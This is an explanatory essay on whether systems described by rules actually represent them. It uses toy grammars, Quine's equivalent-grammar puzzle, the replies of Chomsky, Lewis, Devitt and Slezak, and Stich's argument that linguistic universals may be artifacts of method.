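# When a theory describes a system by rules, does the system represent those rules?

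## What is the difference between fitting a rule and following it?

Scientists often explain systems with rules. Linguists write grammars for speakers, physicists write laws of motion for planets, and biologists use game theory to work out how animals should fight. Such rules can correctly describe everything a system does without showing how the system does it. Philosophers say that behaviour *fits* a rule when it goes as the rule describes, whatever the cause. They say that a rule *guides* behaviour when something inside the system encodes the rule and helps cause the behaviour. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* gives the example of a cyclist rounding a corner. Complicated equations correctly describe her movements, but she doesn't need to know any of them to keep her balance.

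The distinction became a serious dispute in the study of language. In the 1960s the linguist Noam Chomsky, who founded generative grammar, claimed that every speaker of a language knows its grammar, including rules that almost no speaker could put into words.

### A grammar with four rules

A generative grammar is a finite set of rules that determines which strings of words are sentences of a language and assigns them structure. Here is a very small one, Grammar A:

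- S → NP VP
- NP → Det N
- VP → V NP
- VP → *said* S

The arrow means "can consist of". S stands for sentence, NP for noun phrase, VP for verb phrase, Det for a determiner such as *the* or *my*, N for noun and V for verb. Suppose the vocabulary has two determiners (*the*, *my*), two nouns (*guard*, *pass*) and one verb (*checked*). To make a sentence, start from S and keep replacing symbols until only words remain. S gives NP VP. The NP gives Det N, and so *the guard*. The VP gives V NP, and so *checked my pass*. The result is *The guard checked my pass*, a sentence that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Linguistics* (2011) also uses to explain tree diagrams. Its tree under Grammar A looks like this:

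```
                 S
         ________|________
        |                 |
        NP                VP
      __|__           ____|____
     |     |         |         |
    Det    N         V         NP
     |     |         |       __|__
     |     |         |      |     |
     |     |         |     Det    N
     |     |         |      |     |
    the  guard    checked   my   pass
```

Each labelled point in the tree is a unit of the sentence, and a line upward connects it to the larger unit that immediately contains it. So the tree adds to the string of words the claim that *checked my pass* is a unit and *the guard checked* is not.

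Without the *said* rule, this grammar allows exactly sixteen sentences, because any of four noun phrases can come before the verb and any of four after it. The *said* rule puts one sentence inside another and can apply again to its own result, as in *The guard said the guard said the guard checked my pass*. There is therefore no longest sentence, and the grammar's four rules and handful of words determine an infinite set of sentences.

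Now take a rival, Grammar B:

- S → X NP
- S → NP *said* S
- X → NP V
- NP → Det N

X is a category with no traditional name, covering strings like *the guard checked*. In both grammars, a sentence consists either of a noun phrase, a verb and another noun phrase, or of a noun phrase, *said* and another sentence. The two grammars therefore allow exactly the same strings, so logicians call them *extensionally equivalent*. Their trees still differ, because Grammar B groups the subject with the verb and leaves the object outside. Collecting more acceptable sentences will never favour one grammar over the other.

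### The Danish schoolboys

The American philosopher W. V. Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, illustrates the difference with two grammars of English, an old-fashioned one modelled on Latin and a streamlined one by the Danish linguist Otto Jespersen. He supposes that they are extensionally equivalent, meaning that they allow exactly the same sentences. Boys at one Danish school learn English from the Latinate grammar, boys at another learn it from Jespersen's, and they all end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit the speech of all the boys, but each guides only the boys who learned it. Both also fit the speech of native English speakers, although neither guides them, apart from a little schoolwork.

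As Quine defines guidance, a rule guides behaviour only if it is among the causes of that behaviour and the person knows the rule and can state it. The requirement to know and state the rule is strict, and it excludes the native speakers.

The boys' conversation doesn't reveal which of them had which grammar. The reader knows because the story says which school each boy went to. An investigator without the school records would have to ask the boys to recite their rules, and even that would not quite settle which rules they use. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares knowledge used in learning a language to training wheels, which cyclists take off once they can ride. A grown Dane might still recite Jespersen's grammar perfectly but no longer use it. Because a person can state a rule that plays no part in producing his speech, deciding whether he follows it has to depend mostly on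 the causal requirement.

Quine concedes that the two real grammars are not fully equivalent. This matters little, since Grammars A and B are fully equivalent, and he points out that mathematicians are used to different sets of axioms that yield the same theorems. Fitting a grammar is also messier than in the story, because a grammarian has no complete list of acceptable sentences to match. In Quine's account, the grammarian starts from strings that native speakers produce or accept without bewilderment, looks for simple rules that cover them, and occasionally throws out something he actually heard because the rules are simpler without it. He also includes sentences that a native speaker would find bizarre, such as "This stone is thinking about Vienna", an example Quine borrows from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap.

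### Rules that speakers cannot state

Quine describes a middle condition between merely fitting rules and being fully guided by them, in which the rules are "heeded inarticulately". He attributes this idea to Chomsky and his followers. On this view, the native speaker of English is in some sense guided by rules too. The right grammar is the one she has implicitly in mind, and the linguist's job is to find it, not just any grammar that allows the right sentences.

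Quine and Chomsky agree that speakers must have some habit of building sentences out of parts, because English has infinitely many sentences and nobody learns them one at a time. Quine calls this hardly worth the name of a claim. He thinks the real claim is that speakers unconsciously prefer one set of rules to another, equally unconscious set that allows exactly the same sentences. In terms of the small grammars above, Chomsky's view implies that there is a fact about whether a speaker groups *checked my pass* together or *the guard checked*, even though she would accept the same strings either way.

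Quine remarks that English speakers obey every one of the equivalent grammars in the sense that falling bodies obey the law of falling bodies. He says the stronger doctrine, that speakers follow one of these grammars rather than the others, would be interesting if true. He does not call it false, but he asks what observable difference it makes.

His own definition of guidance may be part of the problem, since it requires people to be able to state any rule that guides them. The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Chater (1998), in *Understanding "Rules"*, drop that requirement. For them, a rule guides behaviour if a representation of the rule, conscious or not, helps cause that behaviour. They also distinguish a regularity, which is the pattern in what people do, from a rule, which in the sense that matters for psychology is a statement of that pattern held inside the person. Suppose two drivers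 stop at a red light, one because he knows the traffic regulations and the other, who has never heard of them, because he likes the colour. "If the light is red, stop" describes both drivers, but only the first is following it.

### Planets and organisms

The philosopher Jerry Fodor explains the difference in *The Language of Thought* (1975) by comparing organisms with planets. Planets conform to Kepler's laws. Each moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and moves faster when it is nearer the Sun, but nothing in the planet represents an ellipse. When an organism follows a rule, according to Fodor, a representation of that rule is one of the causes of what the organism does. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn makes the same point in *Rules and Representations* (1988), noting that nobody would explain an orbit by supposing that the planet looks up the laws and uses them. Hahn and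 Chater give tax law as an example of rule-following, because written documents that encode the law cause people to pay particular sums.

Fodor thought that, in creatures like us, deciding is a computation over representations of possible actions. His slogan for this began "No representations, no computations." He meant it as an empirical claim, and did not think that well-ordered behaviour logically implies inner rules. According to Tanney (2009), in *Ryle's Regress and the Philosophy of Cognitive Science*, he allowed that a creature's actions might match its beliefs for some other reason, and that angels might be "rational by reflex".

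Tanney thinks this view runs into an older argument by the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. If acting intelligently always required consulting a rule first, then consulting that rule, which a person can do well or badly, would require consulting another, and so on without end. Fodor answered that a computer reads instructions, but its most basic operations are built into the machine and require no further reading. Tanney replies that this only shows how different computers are from intelligent agents. Fodor's answer seems good enough as an account of mechanism, since a processor does not look up how to fetch its next instruction. But it implies that even in a system full of inner rules, some processes must merely fit a rule that the system does not consult.

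### Three claims behind one phrase

Linguists in Chomsky's tradition have said that a speaker "internalizes a system of rules" or is "equipped with a grammar". Pylyshyn, who was sympathetic, complained that even the people who used such phrases were far from clear about what they meant. The phrases can mean at least three different things, which an invented example can separate. Suppose an engineer builds three machines, each of which can print exactly the sentences Grammar A allows.

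One machine runs on Grammar B. Grammar A predicts its output perfectly, but no part of the machine ever groups *checked* with *my pass*, as Grammar A does. Only the *prediction claim* is true of this machine, meaning that the theory gets the behaviour right. This is all that fitting a rule means, and it is how the planets fit the laws that describe their motion.

Another machine has four circuits, one for each rule of Grammar A. One circuit assembles noun phrases, but it contains no statement about them. The *organisation claim* is true of this machine as well, because each rule in the theory corresponds to a separate cause inside it. At this level of detail, as Pylyshyn notes, the number of rules becomes a fact about the system. A theory with thirty rules describes a different physical object from a theory with forty, even if both give the same output. Evidence for this kind of organisation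 might come from single rules appearing or disappearing independently, as rules of traffic or etiquette do.

The last machine stores Grammar A in its memory as text, and a general-purpose program reads each rule and carries it out. Editing the text changes the sentences the machine prints, with no rewiring. The *encoding claim* is that a system contains the theory's rules and works from them, as this machine does. Pylyshyn makes the claim precise by requiring a structure-preserving mapping from the symbols of the rule to physical states of the system. The state for a complex expression must be made up of the states for its parts, standing in some fixed physical relation. For NP → Det N, the machine needs distinguishable states for NP, Det and N, joined in a way that represents the arrow and the order. The theory also has to specify which features of the notation matter, since some, such as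 the typeface, presumably do not.

All three claims are true of a machine that runs on its stored rules, but only the prediction claim is true of the machine running on Grammar B. A rule that is stored but never read doesn't guide the system, like a grammar rule that a native speaker remembers from school but ignores.

Real systems can be harder to classify than these machines. Pylyshyn's example is early vision, the first stages of seeing, which recover a three-dimensional scene from a flat image. Any flat image could have come from indefinitely many scenes, and the visual system usually settles on one as if it had assumed, for instance, that light tends to come from above. Pylyshyn writes that nobody believes the system uses an explicit representation of that assumption. The constraint is built into the system, and the viewer's beliefs about the scene don't change it. Sherlock Holmes, by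 contrast, uses his assumptions about a crime as he reasons, and a new belief about the suspect changes what he infers next. Psychologists can test whether a process responds to new beliefs in this way.

Chomsky answered that if the best theory of the evidence attributes rules to the speaker, then the speaker has those rules. Pylyshyn agrees but thinks this leaves the main question open, because "has those rules" could still mean any of the three things. He seems right. Philosophers often call Chomsky's middle condition *tacit knowledge*, but using that phrase does not settle whether the speaker is like the machine with four circuits or like the one that reads.

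### The past tense and neural networks

The English past tense shows how easily the prediction claim can be mistaken for the encoding claim. Most verbs add *-ed*, so a psychologist might readily propose that speakers store the rule "add *-ed*", with further rules for families like *sing* and *ring*. Hahn and Chater describe an alternative mechanism without rules, which finds the known verb that sounds most like a new one and forms the new verb's past tense the same way. This might work just as well, because similar-sounding verbs tend to have similar past tenses. Any difference between the two mechanisms would have to show up elsewhere, for example in how learning proceeds over time, which verbs are hard, or how much bad data the learner can tolerate.

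The same doubt arises for artificial neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. A network consists of many simple units, usually in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products, and uses the sum to compute another number, its activation. Activations change with every input, while the weights normally stay fixed after training. Training usually starts with random weights, then repeatedly compares the network's output with the desired one and shifts each weight slightly to reduce the error, over many examples. A language model is a network trained largely to predict the next piece of a text. Current models write grammatical English without anyone programming in rules about noun phrases, so a grammar of English fits them much as it fits people. But their weights could still amount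 to something like the four circuits, something like the stored text, or a sophisticated version of copying the nearest verb. Researchers already disagreed about far smaller networks in 1998, when Hahn and Chater found that some psychologists presented networks as the alternative to rules, while others insisted that networks had rules all along. They argued that part of the disagreement was about levels of description. A system of rules can carry out any computation, and a network can be built to run a system of rules, so whether a network uses rules has no definite answer until someone specifies the level at which to look for them.

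## Can two equivalent grammars differ in which one a speaker has?

Quine considers a sentence with three parts, A, B and C, in that order. One grammar of the language divides it first into AB and C, and another divides it first into A and BC. The two grammars allow exactly the same sentences. If Chomsky is right, speakers have unconsciously settled on one of these divisions, and Quine asks how anyone could find out which.

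*The guard checked my pass* has this form:

```
AB + C:   [the guard checked]  [my pass]
A + BC:   [the guard]  [checked my pass]
```

We can call Grammar B, which has the odd category X, the subject-verb grammar because it makes the upper division, and Grammar A the verb-object grammar because it makes the lower one.

Quine argues that talk of a grammar in the speaker's mind adds something only where two manageable grammars allow the same sentences, and there the linguist needs evidence for preferring one. If every rival to a good grammar were unmanageably complicated, all speakers would presumably have the simple one. Linguists could then keep choosing the simplest grammar that allows the right sentences, and saying that speakers have it in mind would add nothing.

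### Asking the speakers

Quine argues that we can't find the real constituents of ABC by asking speakers whether they are AB and C, a suggestion he calls unimaginative. He lets the language be English so that nobody can blame translation for the problem. "We are moving in an oddly warped circle," he writes. The investigator wants to know what makes a string a real constituent and not just a unit in some linguist's grammar. Until he knows that, he doesn't understand his own question, and he can't learn what it means from a speaker's answer.

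If every speaker gave the same answer, Quine thinks the agreement would deserve attention, but he can't tell what they would be agreeing about. They might share a grammar, or only a way of using the word "constituent". He compares the work of the psychologist Smith Stevens, who had people judge when one sound was twice as loud as another. Their judgments rose regularly with physical volume, though not in direct proportion. People might have the same experiences and describe them in the same way. They might also be making the same mistake about physical volume, or differing in both experience and vocabulary in ways that cancel out.

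A team in Geneva avoided the circle when studying a related question, whether people sense that some sentences are analytic, meaning true by virtue of meaning alone, like "Bachelors are unmarried". The team gave people several untitled lists, one of which contained only analytic sentences, and had them sort new sentences into whichever list seemed to fit. The researchers never used the term "analytic", so nobody had to answer a question that the experimenters couldn't explain. According to Quine, the outcome was at best indecisive.

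### What would count as evidence

Quine allows that it could make sense to say a speaker has one of two equivalent grammars and not the other, if the claim is connected to speakers' dispositions to behave in observable ways in observable circumstances. He suggests looking at which strings speakers accept and also at which transformations of a sentence, or which inferences, they make or accept.

He doesn't work out an example, but one involving inferences is easy to find. *Small arms factory* has the form ABC. Someone who hears it as AB + C will infer that the factory makes small arms, and someone who hears it as A + BC will infer that the factory is small. Their inferences reveal the grouping because the grouping changes the meaning. In *The guard checked my pass*, the grouping apparently doesn't affect the meaning, so a speaker will draw the same conclusions about the guard and the pass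 however she groups the words.

Transformations look more promising, but merely collecting more complex sentences won't help. English speakers can follow *The guard checked my pass* with *and the driver did so too*, where *did so* stands in for *checked my pass*. Nothing stands in for *the guard checked* in quite this way, which seems to favour the verb-object grammar. But speakers can also say *The guard checked and the driver stamped my pass*, which joins two subject-verb strings as if each were a unit. A defender of either grammar can add a rule to cover the sentence that doesn't fit. The two grammars then allow the same strings again, and the linguist has to choose between them on simplicity, as he did before considering the speaker's mind. Quine's suggestion therefore requires evidence that speakers treat one sentence as a transformation of another, in addition to evidence about which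 strings they accept.

The fact that linguists find trees indispensable doesn't show which grammar a speaker has either. Quine agrees that rules for building new sentences are often easier to state in terms of the trees of earlier ones, and he calls this a strong argument for giving whole trees. But that argument is about the linguist's work, and it holds even if speakers have no preference between the two grammars.

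### Lewis's doubt

The philosopher David Lewis reached a similar doubt from a theory of convention in "Languages and Language" (1975). He treated a language as a function that assigns meanings to strings, which could in principle be written as an endless list of pairs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that a population has a language when the language describes a convention governing the population's behaviour. Roughly, people try to speak truthfully in it and trust others to do the same. Such conventions determine which strings go with which meanings, but not which grammar produces the pairs. *‘I’ before ‘E’* (2012), a post on the linguistics blog Faculty of Language, quotes Lewis as knowing "no promising way to make objective sense" of the claim that a population uses one grammar rather than another that generates the same language. Lewis also thought that a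 population might use a language even if nobody in it represented a grammar internally.

Lewis's case is harder than Quine's because his equivalent grammars generate the same strings and assign them the same meanings, so a test using an ambiguous phrase like *small arms factory* couldn't separate them.

The post replies with two procedures for calculating a number:

- F(x) = |x − 1|
- F(x) = +√(x² − 2x + 1)

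Suppose one machine subtracts 1 from x, while another computes x² − 2x + 1 and takes the square root. Since x² − 2x + 1 is the square of x − 1, the two procedures give the same result. For x = 40, the first machine subtracts 1 and gets 39. The second squares 40 to get 1,600, subtracts 80, adds 1, and takes the square root of 1,521, which is also 39. The post's author doubts that Lewis would have called it senseless to say that a machine uses one procedure and not the other. It clearly makes sense, because if neither machine can hold a number above 999, the first will still answer correctly and the second will fail when it reaches 1,600. Procedures that are equivalent on paper can therefore lead to different behaviour when a device with limits runs them.

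Whether people resemble such machines is an empirical question, and *'I' before 'E'* offers some evidence from meaning. Consider *Was the guest who fed waffles fed the parking meter?* English speakers take it to ask whether somebody fed the guest a parking meter. They can't take it to ask whether the guest who was fed waffles put money in the meter, though that would make much more sense. Lewis's list would just pair the string with the first meaning and not the second. The post explains the gap by supposing that children acquire procedures that let a string have several meanings, but only within limits.

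That is a good reason to think procedures explain something the list can't. It doesn't identify the procedure, because several might leave the same gap. Learning is a sensible place to look for differences, because a child hears only a small part of a language, and two procedures that produce the same finished language could still lead her to different guesses while she is learning.

### Chomsky's reply

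Chomsky argues that linguistics has no special problem here, because in any science the evidence collected so far is compatible with more than one theory. Philosophers call this the underdetermination of theory by evidence. Physicists who study the inside of the Sun respond to it by looking for more evidence, not by concluding that there is no fact about what goes on there. Chomsky defended this position in *Reflections on Language* (1975), *Rules and Representations* (1980) and *Knowledge of Language* (1986). According to the philosopher Peter Slezak, in *Linguistic Explanation and ‘Psychological Reality’*, Chomsky thinks his critics demand more of linguistics than of physics, where scientists take the things described by a well-supported theory to be real.

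Chomsky (2007), in *Symposium on Margaret Boden, Mind as Machine*, says the extra evidence can come from acquisition, aphasia (the loss of language through brain damage), neuroscience, biochemistry, "in fact any source". Other languages can also provide evidence because, on Chomsky's view, a genetic component of the language faculty lets every normal child learn whichever language surrounds her. If Japanese turned out to need a principle that rules out subject-verb units, and the principle belonged to that genetic component, it would count against the subject-verb grammar of English. An injury could provide more direct evidence. If a patient could no longer put a verb together with its object but could still combine other parts of a sentence normally, that would be some reason to think that the verb-object unit had been real in her.

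Chomsky also objects to starting from the set of allowed sentences. In his terms, a grammar *weakly generates* strings of words and *strongly generates* structured expressions, such as the trees. He thinks only the structured expressions matter for the study of human language, because they are what connects with systems of thought. So he does not consider two grammars equivalent in any important sense if they produce the same strings with different trees.

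He also doubts that a human language has a definite set of allowed strings. People often understand deviant sentences and use them appropriately. *The child seems sleeping*, from the blog post about Lewis, sounds wrong, but everyone takes it to mean that the child seems to be sleeping. If it is unclear whether such strings belong to English, it is also unclear when two grammars of English allow the same strings. But this objection does not resolve Quine's puzzle. Quine knew that grammarians tidy up their data, and two grammars could agree about every case, clear or doubtful, while still grouping the words differently.

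### Does more evidence settle it?

Evidence can decide between two grammars only if they predict different things, and a grammar alone predicts nothing about brain damage. The prediction about the injured patient depended on the further assumption that speakers build verb-object units with some mechanism that an injury could damage separately. A linguist who adds this assumption is making the organisation claim, that each rule corresponds to a separate cause inside the speaker. Which grammar a speaker has is then as factual a question as which procedure a calculator uses.

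Chomsky often leaves that assumption out. In *Knowledge of Language*, in a passage that Slezak quotes, he says that calling rules causes means only that they are elements of the states that an explanatory theory postulates and that they enter into "our best account of this behavior". The philosopher John Searle had objected in 1980 that this isn't enough. Laws describe a falling body without causing its fall, and Searle wanted independent reasons to think that grammatical rules help cause speech. In *Reflections on Language*, Chomsky had already called the comparison with laws of physics "singularly misleading". His reply has force if the best account of speech is a theory of states inside the speaker. If that account is only the simplest grammar that allows the right strings, then saying that its rules must be causes assumes what Quine questioned.

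So Chomsky seems right that the question has an ordinary answer, at least for any system whose internal organisation is definite enough. But he hasn't shown that speakers have that kind of organisation, or that it matches either grammar. A speaker might group *checked* with *my pass* on some occasions and with *the guard* on others. This would fit the sentences with *did so* and *stamped* rather well, but it would not single out one grammar as hers. Quine says that inquiry could convince him that speakers have an unarticulated system of rules in mind, provided that someone first made the criteria clearer, so he and Chomsky are closer on this than the tone of their exchanges suggests.

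### Grammars of languages instead of minds

Another response is to deny that a grammar has to describe speakers at all. The philosopher Michael Devitt defends this view in "Linguistics Is Not Psychology", a chapter in Barber's *Epistemology of Language* (2003). He and Kim Sterelny had argued for it in the 1980s, and the philosophers Jerrold Katz and Scott Soames had done so independently. Devitt says that Chomsky's response was brief and dismissive.

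The three versions differ. Katz thought that linguists study abstract objects outside space and time, as some philosophers think mathematicians do. Soames argued that a theory of a language is conceptually distinct from a theory of anyone's competence in it, meaning their ability to produce and understand its sentences. Devitt holds that a language consists of physical things people produce, such as sounds and marks on paper. Katz objected that a grammar covers infinitely many sentences, but there can't be infinitely many physical ones. Devitt answers that a grammar, like a scientific law, covers possible cases as well as actual ones, and that saying there are infinitely many sentences means only that the rules set no limit on how many different ones could exist.

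Devitt begins by distinguishing a theory of horseshoes from a theory of the blacksmith's skill. The first deals with iron, shape and nail holes, and the second with whatever in the blacksmith's mind and body enables him to make horseshoes. Some products are also defined by rules, which Devitt calls *structure rules*. For instance, a chess move counts as a move only because it has a place in the system defined by the rules of chess, such as the rule that bishops move diagonally. The rules by which a producer makes the products are *processing rules*. A good chess player must make legal moves, but she might do so without going through any step like "this is a bishop, so it moves diagonally".

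He shows that a system's output can obey a set of rules without the system applying any of them. His example is an imaginary machine that proves theorems in formal logic. One set of rules defines which strings of symbols count as formulas, and another lets the machine derive some formulas from others. The machine applies only the second set to work out what to print, yet everything it prints also obeys the first.

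### The honeybee's dance

Devitt's best example is a honeybee that has found food. Back at the hive, it performs a "waggle dance" on the vertical face of the honeycomb, and the dance indicates the direction and distance of the food. The rule for direction is that the angle between the food and the point on the horizon directly below the Sun, as seen from the hive, equals the angle between the bee's waggling run and a line straight up the comb. If the food lies 40 degrees away from the Sun's direction, the bee waggles at 40 degrees from vertical.

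That is a structure rule, and biologists worked it out long before they understood how the bee follows it. In 2003, Devitt called the process a mystery. Bees might keep track of the food's position by using the Earth's magnetic field or the polarisation of sunlight, but they still had to turn that memory into a dance. He saw no reason to assume they did so by calculating with the rule. It isn't clear that a bee can even represent the spot on the horizon or the angles. The bee's method had to evolve from the parts of an existing insect, and it may be entirely different.

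Whatever method the bee uses, it has to produce dances that obey the rule, apart from mistakes. Devitt says the bee's processing rules must *respect* the structure rule. Likewise, he thinks a true grammar of a human language implies only that something inside a speaker respects the rules of her language. The grammar doesn't show what that thing is or whether it contains any of those rules. He still regards the grammar as the place to begin, because nobody could start to explain how bees produce their dances without first knowing what the dances are like.

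This is a convincing argument against inferring rules in the head directly from a true grammar. It is less clear that it helps with ABC. The sounds of *The guard checked my pass* don't mark how the words are grouped, so something else has to make it true that the sentence, as a physical product, contains one unit and not the other. In Barber's collection, Devitt describes linguistic properties as relational and says the mind or brain probably largely determines them. The choice between groupings would then seem to depend on the speaker after all. Devitt (2023), in *Linguistic Luck*, gives conventions a larger role. He holds that the rules of a language are largely conventional, with some innate syntax, and that scientists should look for conventions mainly in regularities of behaviour. But Lewis's doubt applies here too, since a convention about which forms express which meanings might be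 compatible with either grammar.

Like Chomsky, Devitt leaves performance errors out of a grammar, just as a theory of chess leaves out the moves of a drunken player. This is reasonable for a theory of products. But errors and breakdowns, such as the calculator's failure at 1,600, are some of the best evidence about which of two equivalent procedures a system uses, and a linguist who studies only the ideal products gives up that evidence.

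### Slezak's reply to Devitt

Chomsky's defenders say that Devitt has attacked a view Chomsky never held. Smith (2006) argues in *Why We Still Need Knowledge of Language* that Devitt misdescribes Chomsky's view of the speaker's knowledge and fails to separate the study of what speakers produce from the study of their competence. According to *Spirited Exchanges*, a list of these disputes, Slezak posted a longer attack online in July 2007, and Devitt replied a month later with "Dodging the Argument on the Subject Matter of Grammars".

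Slezak focuses on the word "representation". Devitt takes Chomsky to hold that a speaker has an unconscious, belief-like attitude towards rules that her language faculty represents. On this reading, the rules are what the speaker knows about, and a representation stands for something as a picture does. Slezak says that Chomsky explicitly rejects this sense of the word. For Chomsky, the speaker's knowledge consists in the rules rather than being about them, and a system that embodies rules in any form thereby represents them. Slezak points out that Chomsky compares grammar with insect navigation and birdsong, where nobody supposes the animal has beliefs about the theory.

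If Slezak is right, much of the dispute is merely verbal. Devitt claims only that something unknown inside the speaker respects the grammar. Slezak finds the same idea in *Rules and Representations*, where Chomsky described his work as concerned with "abstract conditions that unknown mechanisms must meet". Devitt objected in correspondence that a grammar that reveals so little about the mind can hardly be about the mind. Slezak replied that psychologists routinely describe what a system computes without specifying how its physical parts do it.

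Devitt's reading has some basis in Chomsky's own words, however. His chapter in Barber's collection quotes Chomsky's 1986 statement that "it is proper to say that a person knows that R", where R is a rule of the person's grammar. That sounds very much like the view Slezak says Chomsky never held. Even if Chomsky's later denials settle what he meant, his earlier wording was unclear.

Slezak's interpretation also makes it harder to answer Quine. If a speaker represents a grammar whenever some unknown mechanism in her respects it, and respecting it only requires producing the right strings, then she represents the verb-object grammar and the subject-verb grammar equally. Chomsky can avoid this by insisting that the mechanism must deliver structured expressions to the rest of the mind. *Checked my pass* would then have to be a unit that other mental processes receive, and the two grammars would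 describe her differently. But Devitt could accept that the difference is real and still ask for the evidence. In a passage of *Ignorance of Language* (2006) that Slezak quotes, he says that choosing among equivalent grammars would take psychological evidence about which rules play a part in processing, "evidence we do not have".

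## Could universal features of grammars come from how grammars are written?

When several grammars allow the same sentences, a linguist has to choose which one to publish. If linguists everywhere choose in the same way, their grammars of different languages will look alike, whether or not the speakers' minds are alike.

Chomsky and his followers draw large conclusions from such similarities. A *linguistic universal* is a feature that supposedly belongs to the grammar of every possible human language, and Chomsky traces universals to an inborn language faculty. The philosopher Hilary Putnam set out this idea in *The 'innateness hypothesis' and explanatory models in linguistics* (1967). On this hypothesis, a speaker is born with a weighting of grammars from a single class. These grammars strongly resemble one another, and the resemblances appear as universals. Putnam had heard Chomsky maintain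 that a human child raised by Martians would fail to acquire language if the Martians' language had a grammar outside this class.

A rival explanation is that some universals are *artifacts of method*, which come from how linguists build their theories and not from speakers. Quine thought translation could produce these artifacts. The philosopher Stephen Stich thought they could also arise later, when linguists choose between grammars.

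### Subjects and predicates in translation

Suppose someone claims that every language he has examined has subjects and predicates. Quine points out that linguists have already translated all those languages into English, "however forcibly". To prove his claim, he only has to point to whatever translates an English subject and an English predicate. Quine asks how finding the construction this way differs from imposing it through translation.

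His worry is easier to see with a language unlike English. *The myth of language universals* (2009), by the linguists Nicholas Evans and Stephen Levinson, describes one kind. In such a language, *This woman caught that huge butterfly* comes out roughly as *that this huge caught woman butterfly*, with markings that show which words describe the catcher and which describe the thing caught. The English predicate, *caught that huge butterfly*, corresponds to the first, third, fourth and sixth words of the other sentence. The markings tie *that*, *huge* and *butterfly* together, but they don't tie *caught* to the butterfly any more than to the woman. A linguist can still call the four words a predicate, but so far the only reason to do so is that they translate an English predicate.

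Quine wanted "an unequivocal behavioral criterion of subject and predicate", something speakers do that would show which words are subjects and which are predicates. He doesn't think it is enough that we can label words this way and then adjust our account of the rest of the language until the English translations come out right. Equivalent grammars make such adjustments possible. He adds that anyone who already attributes one of several equivalent grammars to speakers will find it no harder to attribute subjects and predicates to them too.

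The objection works best against a universal that translation guarantees, and less well when a language could fail to meet the criterion. For example, a linguist could look in each new language for an expression that stands in for part of a sentence, like the English *did so*, and might not find one. If every language turned out to have one, translation alone wouldn't explain it, because translating a sentence doesn't create a stand-in for part of it.

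### Specious universals

In *Empiricism, Innateness, and Linguistic Universals*, Stich (1978) accepts for the sake of argument Chomsky's view that a child who learns a language comes to represent a grammar of it internally. But he objects to how linguists decide which grammar that is. Many grammars fit the evidence for any one language, so linguists choose the one that most resembles the best grammars of other languages. Stich warns that this method has "great potential for generating specious universals", because linguists will write a grammar with a feature familiar from other languages' grammars whenever they can, even when the evidence supports a grammar without it equally well.

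The two small grammars of *The guard checked my pass* show how this could happen. A linguist may have equally good evidence for the verb-object grammar and the subject-verb grammar. If most grammars of other languages have verb-object units, he will choose the verb-object grammar. The next linguist then has one more grammar with verb-object units to imitate.

A toy case makes the size of the effect clear. Take five languages, each with four grammars that fit the evidence equally well. In each language, exactly one of the four has some feature F. If five linguists choose at random and never compare notes, the probability that all five grammars have F is

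(1/4)⁵ = 1/1,024

Five grammars with F would therefore look like a discovery. Now suppose that the linguists work one after another, and each chooses the grammar most like those already published. If the first grammar has F, the other four will too. The first linguist had one chance in four of choosing F, so F will appear universal one time in four, which is 256 times as often as if the linguists had chosen independently.

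The universal could have been a feature other than F. Suppose the other three grammars of each language have features G, H and J, one apiece. All five grammars will share whichever feature the first linguist happens to choose. The linguists are certain to find a universal, and nothing about the speakers affects which one they find. Any science that compares many systems with a single method could have the same problem, including research on features shared across neural networks.

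Still, the five grammars do show that F can be used to describe all five languages. The linguists in this story choose only among grammars that fit, so a language with no workable F grammar would have broken the pattern. If each language had only an even chance of allowing such a description, all five would allow one by luck once in 32 times. The agreement might therefore be a real discovery about languages, although it wouldn't show which grammar the speakers have. The more flexible the linguists' notation is, the less the agreement shows, and if the notation can fit F into any imaginable language, the agreement shows nothing about the languages.

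English speakers usually move question words to the front of a sentence, as in *Who did you come to see?* Evans and Levinson note that Chinese, Japanese and Lakhota speakers leave them in place, saying in effect *You came to see who?* A linguist who wants the movement to be universal can answer that these languages move the word too, but at a level of structure that is not pronounced. He may have good evidence for this, perhaps from what the sentences can mean. But if his main reason is that it makes Chinese look more like English, he is doing what Stich describes.

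### What no child could have learned

Chomsky did not rely only on comparing grammars. In *Reflections on Language* (1975), he argued for a universal from English alone. The philosopher Gabe Dupre, in *Innateness and Language*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, works through the example. *The man is tall* becomes a question when *is* moves to the front: *Is the man tall?* A child who hears only short sentences like these could explain them with either of two rules:

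- Move the first *is* to the front.
- Move the main clause's *is* to the front.

The two rules give different results for a longer sentence such as *The man who is tall is in the room*, which contains *is* twice. The first rule produces *Is the man who tall is in the room?*, which no English speaker would say. The second produces the correct question, *Is the man who is tall in the room?* The second rule is *structure-dependent*, meaning that it applies to words because of their place in the sentence's structure, while the first depends only on word order.

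Chomsky claimed that a person might live for years without hearing a sentence that distinguishes the two rules and would still use the right one without hesitation. He concluded that structure-dependence must be innate rather than learned. He then reasoned that, since humans are not specifically designed to learn English rather than Japanese, an innate principle that holds in English must hold in every language.

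Researchers have disputed how rarely children hear the longer sentences. Stich leaves that dispute aside because he finds arguments of this kind persuasive as evidence that simple, general-purpose learning can't explain how children acquire grammar. But he rejects the further inference that the features children acquire this way are universal. If the evidence available to a child doesn't favour a feature and she acquires it anyway, something in her must be responsible, but it doesn't follow that the same thing would produce the feature in every child.

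In his deliberately outlandish counterexample, children are born with a device that can produce seventeen very different categories of grammar, and only the thirteenth has the feature. The device searches that category if and only if the local word for a certain shade of red has more than one syllable. No scientist would regard the length of a colour word as evidence about sentence structure, so a child who grew up hearing a long word for that shade would acquire the feature without learning it. A child in the next valley, born with the same device, might not acquire it. Chomsky's assumption that humans aren't designed for one language in particular is true of these children, but his conclusion is false.

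Stich also compares innate knowledge of grammars to a library. One library might hold only books with identical first chapters, while another might hold books with nothing interesting in common. A child with either library in her head would know a great deal innately, but only the first library would lead to universal features. Stich doubts that anyone stores thousands of complete grammars, and thinks it more plausible that children have inborn rules for generating them. But such rules could also generate grammars with nothing interesting in common.

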